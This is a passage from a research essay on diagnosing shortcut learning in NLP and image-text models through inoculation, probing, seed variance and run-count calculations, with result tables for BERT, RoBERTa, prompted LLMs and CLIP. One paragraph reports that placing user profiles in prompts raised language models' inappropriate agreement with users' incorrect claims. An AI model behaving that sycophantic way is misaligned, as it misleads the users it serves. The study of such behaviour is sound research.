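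Le and colleagues studied a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Some of the network's neurons responded to the lesion and some to the patch, but others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The retrained last layer kept some of these mixed neurons, since dropping them would also lose information about the lesion.

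The accuracy figures overstate the improvement. On malignant lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but on benign lesions without a patch it fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Neither group has a patch, so most of this change is the model answering "malignant" more often. Retraining on a balanced set would make that more likely anyway, because the original data had over seven times as many benign images. After retraining, the model was also right on 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch, well above the 85.8% without one, so the patch still seems to affect its answers. The researchers had to paste those patches in, and the new layer may have learned to detect signs of the pasting.

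Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced the mixing to a particular step. Each of their images joins a photograph of an object, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut. They replaced one part at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. The object accounted for 95.6% of the total change in a network trained without the shortcut, but 69.9% in one trained with it. Retraining the last layer raised the second figure only to 81.6%.

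Earlier in the network, the digit and the object activate the same feature detectors but at different positions in the image. The network then averages each detector's output over all positions, so the last layer receives the two signals mixed together. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of positions, and trained it along with the last layer, the figure rose to 95.2%. The frozen network therefore contained the target feature, one step before the output used in the usual test. Adding an ordinary extra layer after the average gave only 83.0%, so the improvement didn't come just from having more weights to train.

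The fitting method can also hide a feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse logistic regression with a penalty of τ Σ wⱼ² on the weights. Suppose we rescale the representation so that every direction has the same variance. The penalty then becomes

τ Σ vⱼ² / λⱼ

where vⱼ is the weight on direction j after rescaling and λⱼ is that direction's original variance. If the target feature varies a hundredth as much as another feature, giving it the same influence costs a hundred times as much. A classifier can therefore neglect a feature that is perfectly readable but varies little. The remedy is to do the rescaling, called whitening, before fitting, and Holstege and colleagues find that this can also improve deep feature reweighting. Kirichenko's team did scale each feature separately, but that leaves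 the correlations between features in place. Their penalty uses absolute values instead of squares, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly.

### Collecting the balanced set

Someone has to know the shortcut and label every example for it. Labelling is easier when a program can detect the shortcut, as with negation words or word overlap. Only 182 of the 19,867 photographs in the CelebA validation set show blond men. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that the balanced set can become very small when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong.

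Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the share of counter-examples in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original training set. Retraining on an unbalanced set of the same size is therefore a good control.

Equal-sized groups aren't always best, though. On MNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the groups approached equal size. They attribute this to MNLI needing more examples from the large groups, as earlier work had found. The modest MNLI results above may therefore understate what BERT's representation contains.

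### Objections to reading features from a frozen model

Fitting a classifier to a frozen representation is a form of probing, which has drawn a lot of criticism, partly because the classifier may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the representation. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can score highly even on random control tasks, such as the arbitrary word tags described earlier. The usual reply is to keep the classifier simple and run such controls. Last-layer retraining mostly meets the first condition, because it is linear and uses few examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, so that set is too small to teach the whole task.

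But a linear classifier can still combine general-purpose features into the target feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with images that had a 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. It scored 92.5% when the bottom halves showed other digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs of cars and trucks.

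They compared this with a network trained on whole images in which the top half always predicted the label. That network reached 99% on the digits, so it had learned something about the bottom half. On clothing and vehicles it did about as well as the control. Without the control, a score of 92% on clothing could be mistaken for clear evidence that the network had learned the target feature during its original training.

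Critics also object that a probe can find information the model never uses, but I think this matters less here. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns of this problem with more complex probes.

The model's failure already shows that it doesn't give the feature enough weight, so retraining the last layer tests only whether it could. The new layer also replaces the old one, so the retrained model's predictions depend on whatever features the retraining picks out.

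A harder problem is that the classifier may succeed by using something correlated with the target feature rather than the feature itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical categories that relies on which word it is given. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for telling true statements from false ones that failed once the statements contained "not", and compares them to inference models that learn lexical overlap instead of entailment. The paper still counts the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is absent.

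A balanced set removes only the shortcut that someone has labelled. In a set balanced for negation words, complete word overlap can still predict entailment, and the new last layer can use that overlap. A high worst-group score on MNLI therefore wouldn't show that BERT can tell "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". Testing that would require a set balanced for word overlap and a transfer test on constructions left out of that set.

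## What to conclude when the added examples fail or do harm

If a model answers new counter-examples correctly after inoculation, it can fit such cases, whatever rule it uses. If it doesn't improve, the result shows only that one model didn't learn from one set of examples with one training schedule and one random seed, any of which could be the reason.

According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), a researcher looking for the best model that an architecture can produce should search over seeds, as over any other setting, while one who wants to know how the architecture usually behaves needs many models with varied settings. Whether a model can learn a rule at all is a question about the best attainable model. One well-checked success shows that the model can learn the rule, while repeated failures only make it more likely that it can't.

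### Rival explanations for no gain

A useful first step is to measure accuracy on the added examples. If the model fails on those, either the training didn't work or the model can't represent the difference, just as DA can't distinguish a sentence from one with its subject and object swapped. If it gets them right but still fails on the challenge test, it has memorised them or learned a rule that doesn't extend to the test.

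| Possible reason for no gain | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Raise the dose until the curve levels off, and cover every construction in the test |
| Poor learning rate | Try several rates and see which ones let the model fit the added examples |
| Training stopped too early | Train for longer and record the challenge score after every epoch |
| Wrong labels | Have a second person relabel a sample of the training and test examples |
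| Unlucky seed | Repeat with several original models and several seeds |
| Examples that don't determine the rule | Look for a different rule that fits all of them and fails on the test |

The learning rate can determine the result. When Gupta and colleagues inoculated their table-reasoning model in 2021, they tried rates of 0.0001, 0.00005 and 0.00001, and the model converged only at the lowest. If they had tried only the two higher rates, the inoculation would have failed entirely because of the settings.

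Wrong labels are common even in standard datasets. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI, and all of them got the same 526 of its 9,815 development pairs wrong. Some of those pairs look mislabelled. In one, the premise gives the share of a company's hospital beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The pair is labelled entailment, although the premise mentions no report. If 12 of 100 added examples are mislabelled, those 12 teach the model the wrong answer. With the same error rate in the test set, a model that answered every item correctly would score only 88%.

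Even a large number of added examples may be the wrong kind. Geiger and colleagues found only 38 pairs in SNLI with a negation in both sentences, which could explain why their models didn't learn that "not" reverses an inference. Training on SNLI and MNLI together added about 18,000 such pairs but hardly changed the results. This doesn't show a limitation of the model, because fine-tuning on at most about 1,000 purpose-made pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 2% to 90%. Most of the added MNLI pairs probably contain a negation without requiring the model to reverse anything.

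### Whether the examples determine the rule

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) gives a formal version of this requirement. It defines a simple reference learner that knows how the parts of an example fit together and memorises what each part does. A task is fair if this learner can solve it perfectly from the training data. One way to guarantee this is to include every operation with every input it can receive in the training data.

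Their small illustration uses eight logical sentences of the form "if A, then B" or "if A, then not B", where A and B are each true or false. In this logic, an if-sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Four of the sentences are for training:

| Training sentence | Value of the second part | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then false | False | False |
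| If true, then not false | True | True |
| If false, then not true | False | True |
| If false, then true | True | True |

These show "not" with both possible inputs and "if" with all four combinations, so the reference learner can work out the other four sentences. For example, it can work out "if true, then not true" from the third row, where "not true" is false, and the first row, where "if true, then false" is false.

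Without the middle column, the task is no longer fair. A learner could conclude that "not" makes whatever follows it true. This rule gives the right final value for all four training sentences, but it gives the wrong value, true, for "if true, then not true". More copies of the same four sentences wouldn't help, and failing the test wouldn't be evidence against the learner. Inoculation usually supplies only final labels, so it can have the same problem.

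### Models that failed on fair data

Geiger and his co-authors then built a fair inference task from artificial sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", which combine negation with "every", "some", "no" and "not every". They trained the models on 500,000 sentence pairs, with labels for the phrases inside each pair as well as for the whole pair. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 33%.

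| Model | How it reads the two sentences | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | Separately | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Tree network | Separately | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Separately | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention | Matches individual words | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Joint tree network | Together, phrase by phrase | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| Joint tree network with a richer combining step | Together, phrase by phrase | 99.9 | 90.3 |

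The LSTM fitted almost all the training pairs but got only about half the test pairs right, so it had learned something other than the intended rule. Doubling the size of the word and phrase representations made almost no difference. The two models that did better had the alignment between the sentences built into their structure. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the problem is the architecture of the four standard models.

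This is stronger evidence of a model limitation than a failed inoculation usually provides, because the training data provably contained what the reference learner needs. But that learner is given the tree structure in advance. A model without it has many more rules to choose from, and some wrong ones also fit the training data. When the researchers withheld the phrase labels, every model failed, including the two joint ones.

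The conclusion also didn't extend to later general-purpose models. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned BERT on the hardest version of the task, again with the phrase labels. It scored 88.5%, while a recurrent network without pretraining scored 46.3%. BERT has no built-in alignment between the sentences, so a model can evidently do well without one. The researchers also swapped internal representations between examples and found that BERT partly computes the phrase relations that the labels describe. They found no such structure in the recurrent network. BERT differs from the 2019 models in architecture and pretraining, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

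### How many runs a verdict needs

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the 100 BERT models on MNLI and on the HANS pairs where each heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | Below 0.5 |
| Lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

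The models' MNLI scores don't show how widely their results on lexical overlap vary. On average, any two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI development pairs.

The spread may come from different strategies as well as noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some of the 100 models as using syntax with relative success and the others as treating a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss surface, so a new seed can put the model in the other group.

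The number of runs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, d. Suppose a researcher compares inoculated models with control models and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ / d)² + 1

runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain calculations of this kind for reinforcement learning. With the standard deviation of 12 points for lexical overlap, the formula gives these numbers:

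| Difference to detect | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 4 |
| 20 points | 7 |
| 10 points | 24 |
| 5 points | 92 |

A few runs are enough to confirm a jump from 28% to 70%, but confirming a ten-point gain takes about two dozen.

Inoculation can often be tested with fewer runs, because the researcher can compare the scores before and after inoculation within each run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate how much such paired differences vary. The runs should start from different original models, because ten inoculations of one failed BERT would show only how reliably that model recovers, not how the other 99 would respond.

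The pilot also has to use the model in question. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each model on a small paraphrase dataset, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

Showing no gain is harder still, because a difference that isn't statistically significant could be real. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend choosing a margin before the experiment and accepting "no difference" only if the whole confidence interval (normally 90%) falls inside it. They had earlier compared two training methods with two runs each, using a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found averages within 0.006 of each other. They later calculated that this design had about a 3% chance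 of confirming equivalence. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each. For BERT on lexical overlap, with a margin of 10 points, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 25 runs in each group, and few published reports of Outcome 2 come close to that number.

### Three reasons for a fall in the original score

When the score on the original test set falls, the simplest explanation is forgetting. The two datasets may also have conflicting labels, so that no rule can fit both. HANS, for example, merges neutral and contradiction into one label. Someone who fine-tunes a three-label model on subject-object swaps has to choose between the two, and may not choose as MNLI's crowdworkers would have.

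The remaining possibility is that the two sets of examples have conflicting artifacts, which are accidental cues to the label. A cue that works in the original data may fail or indicate the opposite label in the added examples. A model that stops using the cue will lose points on the original test, but those points never reflected the intended skill.

Training a model on both datasets together helps to tell these explanations apart. If it does well on both tests, the earlier drop in accuracy on the original test was probably due to forgetting. If it doesn't, the researcher can read the original examples it now gets wrong and check their labels. To look for conflicting artifacts, the researcher can train another model on the cue alone, for example by hiding the premise, and split the original test into the examples this model gets right and those it gets wrong. If the inoculated model's accuracy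 drops mainly on the examples the cue-only model gets right, that suggests the inoculated model has stopped using the cue.

The size of the loss also depends on the model. In the test of whether "not" reverses an inference, ESIM lost 31 points on SNLI and BERT lost almost none. Geiger and colleagues also inoculated two simpler models. A recurrent network fell from 81.6% to 74.6% on SNLI, and a model that only combines word vectors fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. Both scored over 93% on the negated pairs. ESIM scored higher on SNLI than both simpler models before inoculation and lower than both afterwards, so a higher original score does not prevent a large loss.

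### The loss on INFOTABS

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues altered tables in the INFOTABS dataset to check whether RoBERTa uses the tables or relies on prior knowledge. Some changes left the correct label the same. For example, they gave the album *Breakfast in America* the running time of the film *Bridesmaids*, and moved the statement about the running time with it. Annotators made other changes by hand to flip the correct label between entailment and contradiction.

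The table gives accuracy in per cent. The original data has three test sets: an ordinary one, one with small wording changes designed to mislead the model, and one with tables on new topics.

| Added examples | Altered, label kept | Altered, label flipped | Ordinary test | Changed wording | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7 | 44.0 | 74.9 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 69.7 | 63.9 | 59.7 |
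| 200 | 75.0 | 50.6 | 69.9 | 63.8 | 58.9 |
| 300 | 74.2 | 52.1 | 67.3 | 62.2 | 57.6 |

With 300 examples, the model gained 8 points on the flipped tables and lost between 3 and 8 on the original tests. Gupta and colleagues suspect conflicting artifacts, and their control supports this. A model given only the hypotheses, without the tables, scored 60.9% on the original entailments and contradictions but 27.7% on the flipped ones. The wording of the hypothesis is therefore a useful cue in the original data but misleading in the flipped examples, so learning to ignore it would raise the score on the flipped tables and lower it on the original tests.

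The other explanations remain possible. In the annotators' cross-check, only 86.6% of the labels on the flipped test examples were correct. If the errors stayed in the data, a perfect model would score about 87%. The lack of neutral examples may also explain part of the loss. The only learning rate that worked was the lowest one tested, so a still lower rate might have caused less forgetting.

### Retraining without the loss

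Lossless inoculation shows how much of the loss a researcher can avoid. Richardson and colleagues searched over learning rates, numbers of iterations and, for BERT, random seeds, then chose the settings with the best average of the two scores. BERT lost little accuracy on MNLI, while its average accuracy rose from 47% to 98% on the six logic sets and from 63% to 98% on the two monotonicity sets, which test whether replacing a word with a more general or more specific one preserves an inference.

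A loss that remains after such a search is better evidence of a real difficulty, and here the loss depended on the task. All the models learned the monotonicity sets while keeping most of their original accuracy. On comparatives, such as who is taller than whom, the models other than BERT lost a lot of accuracy on their original task. DA averaged only 71.7% on the logic sets, and Richardson and colleagues attribute its trouble with comparatives to its insensitivity to word order.

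If researchers average the two scores, a large gain on the challenge set can outweigh a serious loss on the original test. Richardson and colleagues mention the alternative of choosing the model with the best challenge score among those whose original score stays close to its best value. This is safer when the researcher wants to explain the loss.

### Inoculation on 36 phenomena

Chen and Gao (2022) ran the largest of these surveys, *Curriculum*. They collected datasets for 36 linguistic and reasoning phenomena and converted them to natural language inference. They then took a large RoBERTa already trained on four inference datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and fine-tuned it separately on each phenomenon with 10 to 1,000 examples per label.

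The model reached high accuracy on 23 of the phenomena (about 64%) and didn't improve significantly on nine (25%). The failures included monotonicity and deductive reasoning, and the model struggled with reading comprehension in general. Most of the phenomena that recovered were easier by a measure that Chen and Gao calculated from models fine-tuned with and without the input text. A low value means that a trained model gets little from the text, so it is partly another measure of the same failure. Contextual commonsense reasoning was an exception because it had a low value but improved clearly with inoculation.

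Two further tests cast doubt on many of the successes. On 12 phenomena, a model trained on the hypotheses alone also reached high accuracy, so the full model may not have needed the premise. That leaves 11 clearer recoveries. Chen and Gao also divided each dataset into simple and hard examples and trained on one half at a time. The model did well in every combination of training and test difficulty on only eight phenomena, including Boolean, conditional and comparative logic. On relational knowledge, it scored 83% when trained and tested on simple examples and 98% when trained and tested on hard ones, but 38% when trained on simple and tested on hard, and 53% the other way round.

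The failures are also weaker evidence of a fault in the model than they seem. Chen and Gao attribute them to the model "or its training strategy", and the strategy seems to be a problem when few examples are added. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 updates, using eight examples per update. With 100 examples for each of three labels, five epochs come to about 190 updates. If the rate rose steadily, it was still below a fifth of its intended value when training ended. The slow increase matters much less with 1,000 examples per label.

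Another possible explanation for the failure on monotonicity is that Chen and Gao's model learned the training pairs but did not transfer the rule to the test pairs. They took their training pairs from one earlier dataset and their test pairs from others. Richardson's BERT learned monotonicity almost perfectly from up to 3,000 examples, but its training and test pairs came from the same generator, with a vocabulary of 119 words. Accuracy on the added examples would have shown whether Chen and Gao's model had learned them.

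Each experiment was run several times, and the best result was analysed. This makes a failure more convincing, because even the best run failed, but it can also make the successes look more typical than they may be.

### From the result to the next check

| Result | Next check | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| No gain, and the model also fails on the added examples | Other learning rates, longer training, cleaner labels | If it still can't fit them, it may lack the necessary information, as DA does with word order |
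| No gain, although the model fits the added examples | A larger and more varied dose, and a search for other rules that fit | If the examples leave several rules open, the result says little about the model |
| No gain, but a different model succeeds with the same examples | The same range of settings for both models | If the difference remains, it points to a limitation of the first model |
| A gain in some runs only | More original models and more seeds | The model can learn the cases, but not reliably |
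| A gain smaller than the spread between runs | A calculation of the number of runs needed | Until then, there is no verdict either way |
| The challenge score rises and the original score holds | A transfer test and a model that receives only part of the input | If the gain survives both, a data gap is likely |
| The challenge score rises and the original score falls | Training on both datasets together, with settings chosen for both scores | If both scores are then high, the loss was forgetting |
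| The original score falls even with joint training | Relabelling a sample, and dividing the original test by what a cue-only model gets right | A loss mainly where the cue works suggests conflicting artifacts |

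## Applying the test to large language models and trained agents

Inoculation by fine-tuning assumes that the researcher knows what the model trained on. Developers of most large language models keep the pretraining data secret, so outside researchers can't count the exceptions in it, and it may include the challenge set.

These models also take their tasks from a written prompt, which is a third possible cause of failure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages from users whose claims often needed correcting. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The models' weights stayed the same, so only the context can explain the difference. It therefore makes sense to try a better prompt before fine-tuning, since changing the prompt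 takes little effort.

### Whether the model has already seen the test

A high score on a challenge set is weak evidence if the model memorised the set in pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for signs of this in eight language models. They deleted every noun from MNLI pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. With chance at 33%, for example, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65%. The seven models that answer without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a set of pairs people wrote to fool strong models.

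Memorization could explain that difference, since MNLI is old and widely copied. Two of the models belong to the OLMo family, whose pretraining data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found the premises of 21% of the MNLI pairs and of more than 70% of the pairs in the first two rounds of ANLI, which take their premises from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses. The data therefore contains much of the source text but few of the test pairs, at least word for word. Across 80 comparisons, robustness was no higher for items whose premises were in the data than for the others.

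They also created new items, with premises from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026 and hypotheses written by two language models outside the experiment. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions to its crowdworkers, while others avoided known cues, such as putting negation in contradictions. The table gives the range across models.

| New items | Accuracy with all words (%) | Share kept without nouns (%) | Share kept with only nouns and verbs (%) |
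|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI style (168) | 98–100 | 50–75 | 42–59 |
| Without cues (148) | 93–98 | 37–57 | 62–74 |

No model could have memorised these items, yet every model held up better on the MNLI-style items than on the others when the nouns were deleted. The advantage reversed when words like "not", which carry many of MNLI's cues, were deleted. This suggests that the models relied on shortcuts rather than memory. They also scored 93% or more on the cue-free items, so they can draw ordinary inferences without those cues. However, the items were easy, and a single volunteer labelled most of them.

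### Counting what can still be counted

Even when the pretraining data is public, counting exceptions in it is harder than in MNLI, because a web page doesn't come with a premise, a hypothesis and a label. But the data used for later fine-tuning is often available, and it can cause the failure by itself.

Zhang and Pavlick (*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI, then on pairs written by another copy of the same model. They counted 241 MNLI pairs that break the lexical overlap heuristic, close to the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found. The 1.8 million synthetic pairs included 2,194 that break it, about twice the share in MNLI. But the synthetic data also had more pairs that fit the heuristic, so the heuristic was right for 92% of the overlapping pairs, compared with 90% in MNLI.

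Training on an ordinary sample of the synthetic pairs didn't consistently lower the HANS score. But when Zhang and Pavlick then selected the pairs so that every entailment, and no non-entailment, had complete overlap, accuracy on the overlap counter-examples dropped towards zero. This inoculation in reverse shows how far fine-tuning data alone can push a pretrained model towards a heuristic.

For tasks without such a simple rule, *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) breaks the goal into smaller abilities and has a program score how well the dataset covers each. When the researchers deliberately damaged the data for certain abilities, the scores for those abilities fell by 25.6% on average, while the others fell by 2.1%. The scores are therefore a reasonable substitute for a count, though they can't show that the model needs the missing examples.

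### Prompted models on HANS

Published HANS scores for prompted models vary a lot. *C2PO* (2025) reports 65.1% for GPT-4, below the 82% and 88% for GPT-4o mentioned at the start. The models and the prompts both differ, so it's hard to say which contributes more to the gap.

Honda and Oka held the models fixed and changed the prompt. Each prompt had eight ordinary SNLI pairs as demonstrations. In a second version, each demonstration also had an argument for every possible label, and the model wrote such arguments before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

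| Model | HANS, plain | HANS, with arguments | SNLI, plain | SNLI, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 81.0 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7 | 81.7 | 59.6 | 66.1 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 12 points without any counter-examples chosen to break the heuristics, so it must already have been able to handle many of the pairs it had been getting wrong. Some of the gain may come from reasoning before answering. On ANLI, GPT-4o did about as well when told to think step by step as with one explanation per demonstration, although arguments for all the labels helped a little more.

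Three of the models lost between 3 and 7 points on SNLI, even though their weights never changed. After fine-tuning, the same drop would look like Outcome 3, and forgetting would be the first explanation to consider. Honda and Oka suggest that the generated arguments may not match the patterns in the original data, and that some SNLI labels are ambiguous.

All these models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

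### Which rule a model takes from ambiguous demonstrations

Demonstrations in a prompt can have the same gap as a training set. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fit two rules equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could mean sentiment or subject. They then tested the models on texts where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews.

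The original model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions, both relied much more on sentiment than on features like length or punctuation. On inference and question answering, davinci tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 tended to give the dataset's intended label.

Si and colleagues next tried to steer each model towards one feature or the other. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the chosen feature, averaged over tasks. A score of 50% means no preference.

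| Change to the prompt | Intended label: davinci | Intended label: text-davinci-002 | Other feature: davinci | Other feature: text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanation with each example | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Examples that separate the rules | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

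(The averages for the intended label leave out sentiment analysis, where both models already preferred it.)

The last row is the closest to inoculation. Even when the added examples favoured the other feature, text-davinci-002 followed that feature only about half the time. Many of these features are as simple as whether a review ends with an exclamation mark, so I doubt the model was unable to detect them. A few demonstrations do little to counter a strong preference, so we can't infer much about the model's ability from this failure.

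### Stating the rule during fine-tuning

A researcher can also state the intended rule in the training prompts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Llama 3.1 8B learned from 200 arithmetic examples in which the answer was both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. On new examples where the two rules give different answers, it followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

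The researchers then put a sentence before each training example saying which number to use, and left that sentence out of the test. Accuracy fell to 54.2% when the first number was the target and rose to 51.6% when the second was. The sentence did little to determine which number the model used, probably because the model could fit the training answers without it.

Their own method adds a correct description of the rule and a misleading one, and minimises

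L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ and L₋ are the losses with the correct and the misleading description in the prompt, and λ and γ set their weights. The minus sign discourages the model from producing the training answer after the misleading description. Accuracy rose to 96.3% for the first number and 100% for the second, again with no description in the test prompt. The model could evidently learn either rule, so its earlier failures came from examples that didn't determine which one was wanted.

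On HANS, the same method helped much less. It raised accuracy on the non-entailment half by about 8 points for Llama, to 47.5%, and by 5 for Qwen 2.5 7B, to 50.3%, while MNLI scores barely changed. Both models stayed at about 99% on the entailment half, so the gain didn't come just from answering "non-entailment" more often. A description of the rule seems to be a poor substitute for counter-examples here, though the paper doesn't compare the two.

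### From a prompt to light fine-tuning

These results suggest trying the mildest change first and fine-tuning only if it fails:

1. Write new test items with several constructions and both labels, and keep some constructions for a transfer test. Where the pretraining data is public, search it for the items.
2. Test the model with a plain prompt in a few different wordings, and record accuracy for each label.
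3. Add an instruction that states the intended rule. Separately, let the model reason before it answers.
4. Give ordinary demonstrations, then the same number of counter-examples with balanced labels. Only the difference between these two is a gain from the counter-examples.
5. Fine-tune on increasing numbers of counter-examples, with an equally large control set of ordinary examples. Test without the instruction or demonstrations.
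6. Run the transfer test and a broad selection of other tasks, since a general-purpose model has no single original test set.

Adapters are a practical choice for step 5. They are small sets of extra weights that the researcher trains while leaving the model's own weights unchanged, so it's easy to remove them and start again from the same failed model.

A model's preference for one answer can distort any of these steps. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. By raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its above-chance performance. They corrected for the preference by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items before choosing the highest-scoring answer. After this correction, the model kept 49% of its above-chance performance.

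Recovery at step 3 or 4 shows that the model can handle the cases, but not which stage of training left the ability unused. If the model recovers only at step 5, the number of counter-examples used in fine-tuning matters, as it did for BERT. Outsiders can't fine-tune some hosted models, so the test of those models stops at step 4, and a failure there remains unexplained.

### Negation in image-text models

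CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and they handle negation badly. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* by having the models choose the correct description of a picture from four options. On one image collection, CLIP scored 82% when the correct description said what the picture contained, but only 3% when it said what the picture lacked. Larger versions did no better overall.

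The researchers took about 10 million web images, had a language model write captions that mention absent objects, and used an object detector to check that those objects were absent. They made about 30 million negated captions, plus 40 million more arranged as multiple-choice questions. As a control, they fine-tuned on the original captions of the same images. NegCLIP in the table is a version of CLIP trained earlier to be more sensitive to sentence structure. The search columns show the percentage of searches that returned the right picture in the top five. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%.

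| Model | Added training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP | Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CLIP | Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP | Negated captions and questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP | None | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP | Original captions | 70.2 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
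| NegCLIP | Negated captions | 68.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
| NegCLIP | Negated captions and questions | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning on the new data improved CLIP by almost 10 points on negated searches, but the control, fine-tuning on the original captions, improved it by 6.5, so about two thirds of the gain had nothing to do with negation. On multiple choice, the control made CLIP worse, so the gain there does seem to depend on the new data. The largest gains came when training also used a new objective, choosing among four captions, so they can't be attributed to the examples alone.

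The improvement carried over to video, a new kind of input. CLIP's multiple-choice score on video rose from 32.1% to 44.9%, while the control scored 30.8%. The result is weaker evidence that the improvement carries over to new wording, because the same language model helped write the captions for both training and the tests.

Alhamoud and colleagues blame the pretraining data, and *Negation-Aware Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2025) observes that almost all the proposed remedies make the same assumption. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a finding that negation appears in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions, which could still be 2.8 million captions in a set of 400 million. A model can match most of those to the right picture using the other words, so it may learn very little about "no" from them. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) similarly argues that the trouble comes both from the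 scarcity of negation and from how these models define and compare the relation between image and text.

Both explanations probably hold here. A text-only model in the same study kept "a dog" apart from "no dog" and different absent objects apart from each other, so text encoders can represent negation. But reaching a score of 54% to 56% after tens of millions of examples looks much more like learning a new skill than drawing out an existing one. ConCLIP, which other researchers had fine-tuned on template captions with negation, shows the risk of using narrow examples. It learned to separate negated captions from the rest but represented nearly all the negated ones alike, whatever object was missing.

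### Reward models that favour length or agreement

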